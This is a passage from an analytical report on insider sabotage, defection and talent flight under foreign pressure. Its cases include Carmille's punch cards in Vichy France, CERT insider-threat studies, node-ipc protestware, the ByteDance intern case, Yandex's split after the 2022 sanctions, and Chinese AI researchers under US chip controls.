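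An open strike is easier to measure. In May and June 1941 about 100,000 miners in northern France stopped work, mainly over food, pay and conditions, which reduced coal output by roughly 500,000 tonnes. The Germans deported more than 200 of them. Despite the strike and any go-slows, France kept supplying Germany with huge amounts. Economic historians estimate that its payments to Germany exceeded a third of French national income in each year from 1941 to 1943.

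### René Carmille and the punch cards

René Carmille, an army comptroller and punch-card enthusiast, ran the new national statistics agency in Vichy France. According to a popular story, he made sure his machines never recorded who was Jewish and so saved tens of thousands of people from deportation. The Gestapo arrested him in early 1944, and he died at Dachau on 25 January 1945. Lévy (2020), in *Justice pour René Carmille*, defends him against harsh French verdicts but rejects the American legend.

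Carmille certainly worked against the occupier. He used his agency to build a hidden register of demobilised soldiers, so that France could call up about 300,000 men if it got the chance to fight again. The plan failed when German troops occupied southern France in November 1942.

Carmille's role in counting Jews is less clear. According to the statistics magazine Significance, he proposed a national census that would, among other things, identify them. A saboteur might volunteer for such a task to control it, but so might an ambitious official who wanted his machines to process everything. If the results never arrived, he may have blocked them, or his agency may have taken on too much.

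Carmille's work on a new national identity card raises the same problem. His agency had to give each applicant a 13-digit number. Officials expected this to take less than 20 days, but it took several months, and Marshal Pétain's wife received two different numbers. The agency's records suggest that the delays, which look like obstruction, came from beginners' mistakes at first and later from overcareful checking of faulty forms. Carmille also insisted on printing the number on the cards, which made them harder to forge. Some of his staff probably still helped forge them, and some gave the card's design to the Allies, which counts as defection in this report.

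The agency also helped run a system that made people report every change of address. The historians Jean-Pierre Azéma, Raymond Lévy-Bruhl and Béatrice Touchelay judged it one of the regime's most efficient means of repression. Carmille may have wanted it to find his reservists, but the police could use it too.

No one can say how many lives Carmille saved. About a quarter of the Jews in France died in the Holocaust, compared with about three-quarters in the Netherlands, which had a very good population register. Historians usually attribute the higher survival rate in France to other factors, such as its size, its unoccupied zone and help from neighbours. The Paris police also carried out the mass arrests of July 1942 with their own card index, which did not depend on Carmille's machines.

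### Former employees with a grudge

American court and police files contain firmer evidence about computer sabotage. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 incidents between 1996 and 2002 at organisations in sectors such as banking, telecommunications and government. The researchers worked for the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer-security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. They included only cases where the insider mainly wanted to harm the organisation or a particular person, rather than to steal or gain financially.

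Former employees and contractors carried out 59 percent of the attacks. Employers had fired 48 percent of these attackers and laid off 7 percent, while 38 percent had resigned. A specific event or series of events triggered 92 percent of the attacks, most often dismissal (47 percent), a dispute with an employer (20 percent), or a demotion or transfer (13 percent). Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84 percent of cases. Keeney and colleagues also list other motives, such as a wish for respect or dislike of company policy, but not politics or foreign pressure.

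The losses varied enormously:

| Financial loss | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| No reported loss | 19% |
| $1 to $20,000 | 42% |
| $20,001 to $100,000 | 20% |
| $100,001 to $300,000 | 9% |
| $1 million to $5 million | 9% |
| More than $10 million | 2% |

About six in ten organisations lost $20,000 or less, while about one in nine lost more than $1 million. In one of the worst cases, a defence manufacturer dismissed a system administrator who had abused his colleagues and resented his shrinking role. He had arranged for the company to lose its only copy of its manufacturing software. The company put the damage at over $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

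Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008) examined the 30 cases with enough information in *The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*. All 30 saboteurs had unmet expectations, for example about pay, promotion or their freedom to use the company's computers. Ninety-seven percent had been through a stressful event, often punishment by the employer, and the same share had already worried colleagues or supervisors with their behaviour.

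Coercion by a foreign government could cause many of the same disappointments in an AI programme. A company that loses its chip supply may cancel projects, cut bonuses, lay people off or bar some staff from sensitive work. Sabotage could then increase even if nobody at the company cared about the foreign government's demands. The saboteur would blame his manager, and investigators might record the case as an ordinary workplace grudge.

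But a firing or demotion is a very weak predictor of whether a given person will turn to sabotage. American employers lay off or discharge roughly 20 million people a year, and hardly any of them attack their old employer's computers. Neither study compared the saboteurs with employees who suffered similar setbacks and did nothing. Moore and colleagues also warn against generalising confidently from their 30 cases.

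### Programmers who turned their own packages into protests

Modern software relies on thousands of free packages, many of which have a single volunteer maintainer. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a few maintainers altered their own packages in protest, creating what became known as protestware. They had no employer to take revenge on and could have quit at any time, so being unable to leave can't explain their actions.

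The most destructive example was node-ipc, a package that the popular Vue.js framework relied on. *In War and Peace* (2022) describes how node-ipc's maintainer added code in March 2022 that could overwrite files on computers in particular places, which press reports identified as Russia and Belarus. The maintainer also created a package called peacenotwar, which *Ethical Considerations Towards Protestware* (2023) treats separately because it aimed to raise awareness without malicious intent.

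Another package, es5-ext, showed a call for peace on machines set to Russian time zones. It had nearly 13 million downloads a week, according to *Developer Reactions to Protestware in Open Source Software* (2024). Far fewer people must have seen the message, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly and most users were outside those time zones. Press reports put node-ipc at about a million downloads a week, but there seems to be no reliable count of computers that lost files. This report classes the es5-ext message as protest and the node-ipc attack on people's files as sabotage.

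Other developers were angry about node-ipc and filed more than 20 complaints, some calling it malware. The maintainer replied that everything was public and documented. *In War and Peace* quotes one developer who wrote that the trust on which open source had depended was "practically gone". The sabotage also hurt honest maintainers, because users now had a reason to doubt them.

*Developer Reactions to Protestware in Open Source Software* recounts an earlier case unrelated to war, in which the maintainer of another package, colors.js, disrupted it to protest against large companies that used his work without paying. The cases prompted by war show that strong feelings about a foreign conflict can lead a few programmers to sabotage their own work. Most AI engineers have more to lose, including a salary and perhaps valuable shares, and their colleagues usually review their code.

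### The ByteDance intern

The best-documented case of alleged insider sabotage at an AI company is from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024 it confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) put the damage at $10 million in its headline.

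ByteDance said it had dismissed the intern in August and that he belonged to its advertising technology team, Chen reported in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. He was a doctoral student apparently unhappy about how the company allocated its resources, according to Quinn's *ByteDance Sacks Intern After AI Interference*. ByteDance also stressed that he had never interned in its AI Lab.

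Rumours on Chinese social media claimed that the intern had disrupted a system with more than 8,000 graphics chips and cost ByteDance millions of dollars. ByteDance denied the claim about the chips and called the reported losses "grossly exaggerated", according to International Business Times' *TikTok Owner Fires Intern For Sabotaging AI Research, Downplays Damage*.

In November 2024 ByteDance sued a former intern in Beijing, demanding 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) for its losses, 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology, according to *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern* (Xu, 2024). ByteDance accused him of tampering with code, according to Chen, and the Haidian District Court accepted the case.

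The $1.1 million claim is about a ninth of the figure in the headline, but it isn't an independent measure of the damage either, because ByteDance had reason to play down the harm in public and to claim as much as it could prove in court. Neither figure necessarily includes the time other engineers lost looking for the cause.

The reported motive was a complaint about the employer, much like those in the CERT cases. US export controls might have made such disputes more likely by making computing power scarcer in China, but that is only a guess. If they did, the US government would have contributed to the sabotage without the intern intending to help it.

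### Why sabotage can look like bad luck

ByteDance's engineers had trouble finding the source of the disruption, according to the Chinese outlet Jiemian. This account comes second-hand from the security company Cybersecurity Help's *ByteDance fires intern for allegedly sabotaging internal AI model*, but it is plausible because large training runs often fail without any interference. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, while training its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 graphics chips. It attributed most of them to hardware.

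A model's poor performance is even harder to explain than a crash. Many research ideas fail, and poor results can also come from bad data, unsuitable settings, coding mistakes or sabotage. Weeks may pass before anyone notices the problem, and by then many people may have changed the system.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026) note in *AI Integrity* that two training runs with the same code and data will not usually produce exactly the same model, so auditors may be unable to repeat a run and may struggle to rule out foul play. They expect developers to notice a large drop in a model's abilities fairly easily by comparing the model with earlier saved versions. However, this comparison would not show whether the drop was deliberate.

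Because deliberate damage is rare, even good investigators will mostly accuse innocent people. Suppose 2 of 1,000 failures are deliberate, and investigators identify 90 percent of those but wrongly flag 2 percent of the rest. They will flag about 2 real cases and 20 innocent ones, so more than nine in ten of their suspicions will be wrong. Managers at Iran's Natanz plant reportedly dismissed staff over faults that foreign software had caused. A false accusation might also make a loyal engineer resentful enough to commit sabotage.

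### What might prevent it

Banerjee and Aarne recommend limiting who can change training data and requiring more than one person to approve such changes. They would require several people to approve a new model before its release. Developers should keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and records of where their data came from and what anyone did to it. Regular audits of the data and saved models would give investigators something to check when a result looks wrong.

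The CERT cases suggest that simpler measures matter too. In 26 percent of them, former staff could attack because their employers had not closed their access. System logs helped identify the culprit in 70 percent of cases. Keeney and colleagues also advise companies to set up formal complaint procedures and pay attention to employees who have suffered a setback at work. These steps could reduce the desire for revenge, which access limits do not affect.

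Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of their proposed security measures would slow researchers down, and that dividing knowledge between teams lowers productivity and leaves only a few people who understand the whole system. These drawbacks would do the most harm to a programme that has already lost chips or staff, which would also suffer more if one of those few people left. Senior executives can often override the controls, so the rules constrain them far less than junior staff.

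There is little direct evidence on which measures work. Moore and colleagues wrote that their cases taught them much more about what organisations should not do than about what they should. The more recent *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, by Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021), recommends separating duties and monitoring privileged users, but also giving staff positive reasons to support the organisation. An AI company under foreign pressure may be tempted to adopt only the monitoring, because it can do that quickly.

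### Estimating frequency from detected cases

The 49 CERT cases over seven years average seven a year. The true number in the sectors covered would be about 70 a year if one in ten acts of sabotage reached the files the researchers searched, and about 7,000 if only one in 1,000 did. Keeney and colleagues can't say which is closer, and they note that companies may not report sabotage because they lack evidence or fear bad publicity.

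CERT's collection has since grown to more than 3,000 insider incidents of all kinds, including fraud and theft. According to Gardner and colleagues, it includes only incidents in which a court convicted the insider or found him liable. Adding more cases therefore gives a better picture of insiders who get caught, but not of those nobody suspects. Surveys can pick up unprosecuted cases. In one that Gardner and colleagues cite, 60 percent of organisations had at least 20 insider incidents in a year, but this figure is hard to compare because "insider threat" often includes honest mistakes.

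Undetected cases also mislead investigators about who commits sabotage and why. Suppose companies suffer ten dramatic attacks by former employees and ten quiet slowdowns by current ones. If investigators discover 90 percent of the attacks and 10 percent of the slowdowns, they will record nine attacks and one slowdown. They will conclude that former employees commit 90 percent of sabotage, when the true share is half. The 59 percent in the CERT study may be too high for the same reason.

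A laboratory could learn more about its own risk by investigating its failures than by reading court records. Suppose a laboratory with 1,000 employees investigates every serious failure for three years and finds no sabotage. A standard statistical rule divides three by the 3,000 person-years observed, giving an upper limit of one act per 1,000 person-years, or about one a year at that laboratory, with 95 percent confidence. This assumes that investigators would recognise every case. If they would recognise only half, the limit rises to two a year. They would probably recognise far fewer than half of the slow, deniable acts of sabotage that the OSS recommended.

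## What happened to Russia's technology companies and programmers after the 2022 sanctions?

Russia after February 2022 is the clearest large case of software organisations coming under sudden coercion. Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, Western governments restricted sales of advanced components to Russia, foreign partners cancelled contracts, and the European Union began to sanction technology executives. But programmers also faced a war, new laws against criticising it and, from September, mobilisation. Any of these could make a programmer leave, so the number of departures doesn't measure the effect of sanctions. Timing and comparisons with neighbouring countries help to separate the causes, but only roughly.

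### Tracking programmers through GitHub

*Digital traces of brain drain* (Wachs, 2023) gives the most careful early count of programmers leaving Russia. It uses data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code and can state where they live. An earlier census had recorded users' locations in February 2021, a year before the invasion. It covered users who had made at least 100 commits, or recorded changes to code, in public projects during 2019 and 2020. Wachs revisited about 45,000 of their profiles in June and November 2022. His comparison group was ten countries in the region that were not directly involved in the war: the Baltic states, Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and Serbia.

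| Location in February 2021 | Developers | New country by June 2022 | New country by November 2022 | No valid location by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 15,543 | 7.4% | 11.1% | 13.2% |
| Belarus | 2,343 | 12.2% | 16.8% | 8.8% |
| Ukraine | 6,939 | 3.0% | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| Ten comparison countries | 19,808 | 2.3% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

By November, Russian developers were about four times as likely as those in the comparison group to list a new country. The gap of 8.3 percentage points amounts to about 1,290 people in this sample. The true figure could be much higher, because more than one in eight Russian developers had removed their location or replaced it with something like "the moon". Some of them had probably left, while others may have stayed but no longer wanted to show that they lived in Russia. Wachs could not tell the two groups apart.

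The figure may also be too high. A freelancer in Moscow could keep foreign clients more easily by claiming to live elsewhere, and some of those who did move may have left before the invasion. The comparison group helps with the second problem if people across the region would otherwise have moved at similar rates.

The developers who left had been more productive than those who stayed, at least by GitHub's measures. They averaged 418 commits in 2019 and 2020, against 301 for those who still listed a Russian location. They also averaged 3.6 collaborators, against 1.4. They were 11.1 percent of Russian developers but had made 14 percent of the commits and had about a fifth of the links to developers abroad.

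Wachs also tested how much the developers who left mattered to the network of Russian developers, linking any two who had worked on the same project. Removing the leavers broke the network into more pieces than removing the same number of developers at random. Contributors to a large project may never deal with each other, but he got similar results when he counted only projects with ten or fewer contributors.

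Foreign contacts probably made leaving easier. Of those who left, 43 percent had collaborated with someone abroad, compared with 24.3 percent of those who stayed. 11.5 percent moved to a country where they already had a collaborator, compared with 0.4 percent when Wachs shuffled the destinations at random. In the earlier inequality for an engineer's choice, these people had a better outside option. If an AI laboratory relies on researchers with good contacts abroad, those researchers may be the first to leave.

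### Leaving the country without leaving the job

The Russian government's estimate was close to Wachs's. In December 2022 the digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament that up to 10 percent of IT company employees, about 100,000 people, had left that year and not come back, according to Interfax's *About 100,000 IT specialists left Russia in 2022* (2022). He added that 80 percent of them still worked for Russian companies.

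If the minister was right, Russia's companies lost only about 20,000 of these people, or 2 percent of the workforce, and the other 80,000 had left the country but were still insiders in the sense used here. Shadayev had an interest in making the losses look small, but his policy advice fit his claim. He advised against strict limits on remote work because they might push people towards foreign employers, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Says 100K IT Specialists Have Left Russia This Year* (2022).

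Other politicians wanted tougher measures. Vyacheslav Volodin, the speaker of the lower house, called for higher taxes on workers who had moved abroad. BusinessWorld quotes a product designer who thought about one in four of her colleagues would resign if forced to return. Trying to force remote workers home can therefore make them quit.

Russia also offered rewards. Parliament considered guaranteed exemption from military service and free flights home, according to The Bell's *Russia's IT exodus and the Kremlin's futile efforts to reverse it*, and banks approved more than 50,000 subsidised mortgages for IT workers in about two years. In April 2024 the ministry claimed that two-thirds of those who left in 2022 had returned, as Interfax reported in *Two thirds of IT specialists who left Russia in 2022 returned* (2024). The ministry also said the number of IT staff grew by 13 percent in 2023,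 to 857,000. Many of the new staff may be beginners, and recruiters had told The Bell that experienced people were the hardest to find.

A later study using GitHub data suggests that far fewer returned. *Catch-Up and Come Home* (Varga, Kollányi and Wachs, 2026) found that 3.6 percent of developers who left Russia came back within five years, compared with 8.8 percent of those who left any country. But these figures cover people first seen abroad in 2016, 2019 or 2021, so they exclude everyone who left because of the invasion. The study also has no data for 2022 or 2023, so a programmer who fled in September 2022 and came home a year later would appear never to have left.

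The ministry and the GitHub study could therefore both be partly right, if many people returned quickly and those still abroad in 2024 mostly stayed there. Varga and colleagues found 18,453 developers who had left Russia between 2012 and 2026, only 373 of whom had returned. People are often slow to update their profiles, so the true number of returns is higher, but the figures still make a large wave of returns after early 2024 look unlikely.

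Surveys inside Russia can't show how programmers as a whole responded to the sanctions, because they miss the people who left. In HSE University's *Majority of Russian IT Specialists Do Not Plan to Relocate*, 38.4 percent of respondents thought the outflow was weakening because those who wanted to leave had already gone. If they were right, the calm that followed was partly due to these departures, as it was in Germany's most heavily bombed cities.

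### Yandex divides in two

Yandex ran Russia's leading search engine and ride-hailing service. Its Dutch parent company, Yandex N.V., was listed on the Nasdaq exchange in New York, which suspended trading in its shares within days of the invasion. Western partners also pulled out, including the American food delivery company Grubhub, which ended a robot delivery project with Yandex (Fortune, 2022).

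Two of Yandex's top executives resigned because of sanctions. In March 2022 the European Union sanctioned Tigran Khudaverdyan, the deputy chief executive, who had attended a meeting between Vladimir Putin and business leaders on the day of the invasion. In June it sanctioned Arkady Volozh, the co-founder and chief executive, who had lived in Israel since 2014. Elena Bunina, who ran the Russian business, also left in spring 2022, though she was not under sanctions. She told colleagues that she could not work in a country at war with its neighbours.

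Yandex also came under pressure at home. Its news service had become a liability because Russian law limited which outlets it could show, and in September 2022 the company sold it to VK, a state-controlled rival. Two months later the board announced that it was looking for a way to restructure the whole group. According to Yandex's *Shareholder Circular* (2024), the board did this because sanctions and export controls had made auditors, banks and suppliers reluctant to work with the company, and because new Russian laws threatened its control of its Russian businesses.

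In January 2023 someone posted about 45 gigabytes of Yandex's source code on a hacking forum. It included the code behind many of the company's services and a long list of the factors its search engine used to rank pages. Yandex denied being hacked and said the code came from an internal repository and was out of date. A former Yandex executive told reporters that an employee had leaked it for political reasons and had not tried to sell it. The files were dated 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion, which fits that account, but file dates are easy to change.

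If the former executive was right, this was an insider leak rather than a defection, because the code was available to everyone, including competitors, and not given to a particular rival or government. No one has publicly identified the person responsible, so the war is only a plausible motive, and no evidence links the leak to sanctions.

Volozh waited until August 2023 to condemn the invasion, which he called "barbaric". The European Union lifted its sanctions on him seven months later. Oleg Tinkov had waited more than a year for relief from British sanctions. Volozh already lived abroad and had given up his post at Yandex, so he had less to lose by speaking out than an executive in Moscow would have.

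### The sale and its price

On 5 February 2024 Yandex N.V. announced that it would sell all its Russian businesses for 475 billion roubles, then about $5.2 billion. Russian law required owners from "unfriendly" countries to sell for no more than half of fair value. The whole group had a market value of about $10.2 billion in the three months before the announcement, and nearly $30 billion in 2021, according to The Moscow Times (2024).

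The sale also needed Putin's personal approval (*Rebranded Yandex Launches AI Venture in Europe After Russia Exit*, The Moscow Times, 2024). The buyers were a group led by Yandex's Russian managers, who took 35 percent of the purchasing fund, the largest stake. A fund owned by the oil company Lukoil took 15 percent, and three businessmen took the rest. *Yandex N.V. to reinvent itself after leaving Russia* (Kozlov, 2024) repeats a report that one of the three had links to Yuri Kovalchuk, a businessman close to Putin.

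The first stage of the sale closed on 17 May 2024 and the second on 15 July. By then the deal was worth about $5.4 billion, of which the Dutch company received $2.8 billion in cash and the rest in its own shares, according to Nebius' *YNV announces successful completion of the divestment of its Russia-based businesses* (2024). Four Russian directors resigned in May because the terms of the sale required it, not in protest. The Dutch company took the name Nebius Group, and Volozh returned as its chief executive.

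| | Russian Yandex | Nebius |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 95 percent of more than 26,000 employees | About 1,300 employees, including roughly 1,100 senior engineers |
| Code | The existing software and the Yandex brand | Temporary licences to that software during 2024, while it built its own |
| Data | The Russian services and the data of their users | The data of its own international businesses |
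| Machines | The data centres in Russia | A data centre in Finland with 2,800 graphics chips and room for 15,000 |
| Business | More than 95 percent of revenue | AI cloud computing, data labelling, self-driving cars and online training |

The side under the Russian government's control therefore kept the code and data. This had been likely since 2019, when Yandex gave a foundation a veto over major sales to calm officials' worries about foreign influence. Directors named by the foundation could also block transfers of Russian users' data to foreigners. Nebius relied mainly on its staff, and Kozlov reports that most of those in research and development were former Yandex employees who had left Russia after the war began.

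The contract bars Nebius for five years, with some exceptions, from hiring people from the Russian business or competing with its main services. An engineer who had stayed in Moscow could still move abroad after May 2024, but could not easily join Nebius. Yandex also cancelled unvested share awards for staff who stayed with the Russian business, while those who went with Nebius kept theirs.

### How the two companies have done since

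Both companies have grown. Russian Yandex's revenue rose from about 1.1 trillion roubles in 2024 to about 1.4 trillion, or roughly $17 billion, in 2025. These figures show that it could survive the loss of many engineers. They are weak evidence of how good its technology is, because Russian prices also rose quickly in those years and several foreign competitors had left the market.

Yandex has continued to develop language models without legal access to the best American chips. It has disclosed that it trained one of them, YandexGPT 5 Pro, starting from Qwen, an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba. This saved computing power and some of the work that its departed specialists might have done.

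Nebius is much smaller by revenue, with about $530 million in 2025, but investors value it highly. Its shares resumed trading on Nasdaq in October 2024, and in September 2025 it signed a $17.4 billion contract to supply Microsoft with computing capacity. A German market page that carries Yandex's sale announcement shows an undated Nebius share price of €193.79, probably from 2026. At that price, the 199 million shares that existed after the sale would be worth about €39 billion, more than all of Yandex was worth before the war.

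The engineers who left Russia clearly helped make this possible, but so did the worldwide shortage of AI chips and the $2.8 billion from the sale. Nebius, unlike Russian Yandex, could legally buy Nvidia's best chips and raise money in New York. The difference in value between the two companies is therefore a poor measure of how much talent Russian Yandex lost.

### The Linux maintainers

Linux, the free operating system that runs most of the world's servers, relies on maintainers to review and accept changes to particular parts of its core, the kernel. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, removed about a dozen people, most with Russian email addresses, from the list of maintainers. He cited only "compliance requirements" and said those removed could return if they supplied enough documentation.

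Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, refused to reverse the decision. Another senior developer then explained that the rule depended on a person's employer, and that nobody could be listed as a maintainer if they worked for a company under US Treasury sanctions or for one it owned or controlled. Some Russian developers felt that the project had treated them as suspects because of their nationality. One of those removed, Serge Semin, wrote a long farewell and gave up his volunteer work on the kernel.

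Russia's digital ministry responded by talking about building a separate Linux community with friendly countries. Anyone can copy the kernel, so Russian companies kept access to the code, but their employees lost their say over what went into the shared version. The split was small, since the dozen maintainers removed were a tiny fraction of the project's total and no important rival kernel seems to have come of it. But compliance rules alone caused it. The volunteers had worked together through more than two years of war, and nobody had accused those removed of damaging the code, as node-ipc's developer had damaged his own package.

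Shared projects may recover from such exclusions if the rules change. From July 2019 to January 2021, GitHub restricted some services in Iran and several other sanctioned places. *The Impact of Sanctions on GitHub Developers and Activities* (Fan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues, 2024) followed 5,743 Iranian developers who had joined by 2019. About a third stopped contributing during the restrictions, while the rest found ways to carry on. Of those who stopped, 96 percent came back afterwards. But the study included only people who were active in 2022, which left out almost everyone who had quit for good, so that return rate is far too high.

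### What sanctions can be credited with

Sanctions explain only part of the exodus of IT workers. A source close to the ministry told The Bell that about 35,000 left in the spring of 2022 and another 70,000 to 80,000 after the mobilisation order in September. Men and women left in roughly equal numbers in the first wave, but men outnumbered women two to one in the second, as one would expect if men feared conscription. If these figures are right, about two-thirds of the departures followed mobilisation, so sanctions could have been the main trigger for at most a third. That third also includes people who opposed the war or feared arrest.

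The GitHub data suggest that the first wave was relatively larger. Russia's rate exceeded the comparison group's by 5.1 percentage points in June and 8.3 in November, so about 60 percent of the excess had appeared before mobilisation. But Wachs's sample consists of very active programmers with many foreign contacts, who may have left earlier than most. He also took his second snapshot only seven weeks after the order, when many recent arrivals had probably not updated their profiles.

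Belarus makes it even harder to attribute the departures to sanctions. It was also under Western sanctions but had no mobilisation, and its developers left at an even higher rate than Russia's. Many had reasons to leave that predated the invasion, because the government had violently suppressed protests after the disputed 2020 election. *Frontlines and faultlines* (2026) argues that the economic and political risks created by sanctions sped up the departure of academics from Russia, but the war created many of the same risks.

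Some Western measures probably kept people in Russia. Visa and Mastercard stopped Russian bank cards from working abroad in March 2022, and the European Union ended its simplified visa procedure for Russians that September. The most popular destinations in the first wave were countries that Russians could enter without a visa, such as Armenia, Georgia and Turkey. A policy designed to draw programmers away would have made it easier for them to travel and open bank accounts.

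Sanctions better explain what happened to organisations. They forced Khudaverdyan and Volozh out of Yandex, cut the company off from partners and auditors, and led directly to the change in the list of Linux maintainers. Yandex would probably not have broken up in 2024 without them. But its owners could also see that the Russian government wanted control of the company, and the government set the terms of the sale. Together, the sanctions and the government's pressure made it impossible to run Yandex as one company inside and outside Russia.

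There is little public evidence that sanctions made Russian programmers defect. The closest case is the Yandex leak, which was probably politically motivated. Other defections may have gone unnoticed, because secret recruitment by foreign intelligence services would not show up in GitHub profiles or company reports. The available evidence mostly shows programmers relocating, often while keeping the same employer.

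## Have export controls driven people out of China's AI companies?

The share of the world's leading AI researchers who work in China has risen since American chip controls began in October 2022. Russian programmers left in large numbers that year, but sanctions, war and mobilisation came within months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. China's AI companies have faced the chip controls without a war at home. The controls did force out some American citizens and residents, but under a rule that applied to chip factories.

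### The rule on "US persons"

The controls began with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The rule restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, the tools to make them and computers that contain them. A company that cannot buy chips may look for other suppliers or write more efficient code, and neither requires staff to leave.

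The same rule set the licence requirement for "US persons" who support advanced chip plants in China. The term covers American citizens, green card holders and foreign nationals who live in the United States, according to Semiconductor Digest. This restriction took effect on 12 October, five days after the first of the other measures, according to *BIS issues interim final rule to implement additional export controls* (2022), a summary by the law firm Thompson Hine.

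An engineer with an American passport at such a plant could resign, hope for a licence or give up her citizenship. If she just kept working, she risked prosecution in the United States. Sixth Tone reported that one investor called the choice "inhuman".

Estimates of how many people faced this choice vary. Evertiq reports 43 American senior executives at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. *Biden's chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China's semiconductor firms* (Gordon, 2022) puts the number of executives who might be affected in the hundreds. The figures are compatible, since many chip companies are not listed and many executives rank below the top.

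There is no reliable count of those who left. Asia Times repeated Chinese media reports of many resignations, and Semiconductor Digest named several companies where American staff had reportedly quit within days, including the memory chip makers YMTC and CXMT. IR Insider's *Chinese Americans Fired in Semiconductor Industry Exodus* claims that more than 200 Chinese Americans had left China by 18 October. It gives no source for the figure, and an accurate count seems unlikely only six days after the rule took effect.

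TechSpot's later report, *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working*, says that fewer people were likely to be affected than observers had feared. Some may already have been thinking of leaving. RSIS (2022), a Singaporean research institute, noted that China's strict COVID rules had driven away some American chip specialists before October, and that the ban might be "the last straw" for others who were hesitating. Others gave up their American status to stay. Gerald Yin, founder of the equipment maker AMEC, returned to Chinese citizenship, according to the company's filings.

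A few of those who left were hard to replace. Fudzilla's *Yangtze Memory Technologies forces US employees to leave* quotes a senior YMTC engineer as saying that some of the Americans had been key to the company's memory chip breakthroughs. Fudzilla is a weak source, but the claim is plausible because Chinese chip companies had recruited these people for their American experience. YMTC still released more advanced chips in the following years.

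The 2022 rule probably caused dozens of departures, and perhaps a few hundred. Nobody has shown that the people who left took secrets with them. The rule did not stop Americans from working on language models at ordinary Chinese companies, so these departures are little evidence of what happened at DeepSeek or Alibaba.

### Where the leading researchers work

Statistics on AI researchers mostly come from samples of authors at NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference. Researchers record where these authors work and where they earned their first degrees, which is a rough guide to where they come from. The most recent large study is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang (September 2026). Its sample of 10,280 people is about 40 percent of the authors at the 2025 conference, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην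 απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), a Greek account of the study.

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the corresponding figures for 2019, from an earlier study of 675 authors.

| Conference | All authors: working in China | All authors: working in the US | Authors with a first degree from China: working in China |
|---|---|---|---|
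| 2019 | 11% | 59% | 37% |
| 2022 | 27% | 46% | 57% |
| 2025 | 41% | 34% | 69% |

The samples differ in size and method, so small differences mean little. But the last column rose by 12 points after 2022, when it should have fallen if the chip ban had driven researchers abroad. It had risen faster before the ban, by 20 points in three years, partly because the pandemic made travel difficult. The ban could therefore have slightly raised or lowered the number of people who stayed.

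Authors who took their first degree in China and worked there rose from 26 percent of the sample in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025. Roughly half of that rise came from China producing more researchers and half from a larger share of them staying. The share of authors with a first degree from China grew from about 46 to 57 percent, and the share of those graduates working in China grew from 57 to 69 percent. If only the first share had grown, the total would have reached about 32 percent (57 × 0.57).

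The number of researchers with Chinese first degrees working abroad almost certainly rose between 2022 and 2025. They made up about 18 percent of the 2025 sample, compared with 20 percent in 2022, but the conference roughly doubled in size in between. InfoCom reports that the share of America's AI researchers with Chinese first degrees has also risen by four percentage points.

Very few foreigners have moved the other way. In the 2025 figures, nearly all authors who work in China have Chinese first degrees. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, one person had moved in the opposite direction.

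Conference authors are an imperfect stand-in for company staff. Many are students, who make up 47 percent of China's AI researchers but 30 percent of the West's, according to La Nación's *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*, a translation of an Economist article. Most of these students have yet to choose an employer or a country. *China AI Atlas*, a website that maps researchers' careers, warns that recent graduating classes are so large that they distort any snapshot of who stays and who returns.

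### Researchers who came back from the United States

Sheehan and Zhuang followed up the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and were studying or working at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. With a sample this small, the true share who went to China could be from about 5 to 18 percent. Historically, about 90 percent of Chinese researchers who took doctorates in the United States stayed long term, so the share of this group who stayed was not unusual.

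Of the ten who returned, two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, started Moonshot AI in 2023, several months after the chip controls began, knowing that it would have trouble buying the best hardware.

Senior researchers have returned to China more often since then. InfoCom's *Η επιστροφή κορυφαίων επιστημόνων AI στην Κίνα ανατρέπει τις ισορροπίες* (2026) cites recruiters who counted more than 30 senior researchers moving from the United States to China in the twelve months to April 2026, up from fewer than ten the year before. The Economist's wider count of conference authors shows the same trend. Among Chinese AI researchers with graduate degrees from abroad, 12 percent had gone home in 2019 and 28 percent in 2025, according to The Business Times' *归国者*.

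Scientists were returning to China in growing numbers long before the controls. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026) counts 31 scientists of all kinds who returned in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. Hardly any of the 2022 returnees can have been reacting to a rule published that October.

### DeepSeek's home-grown staff

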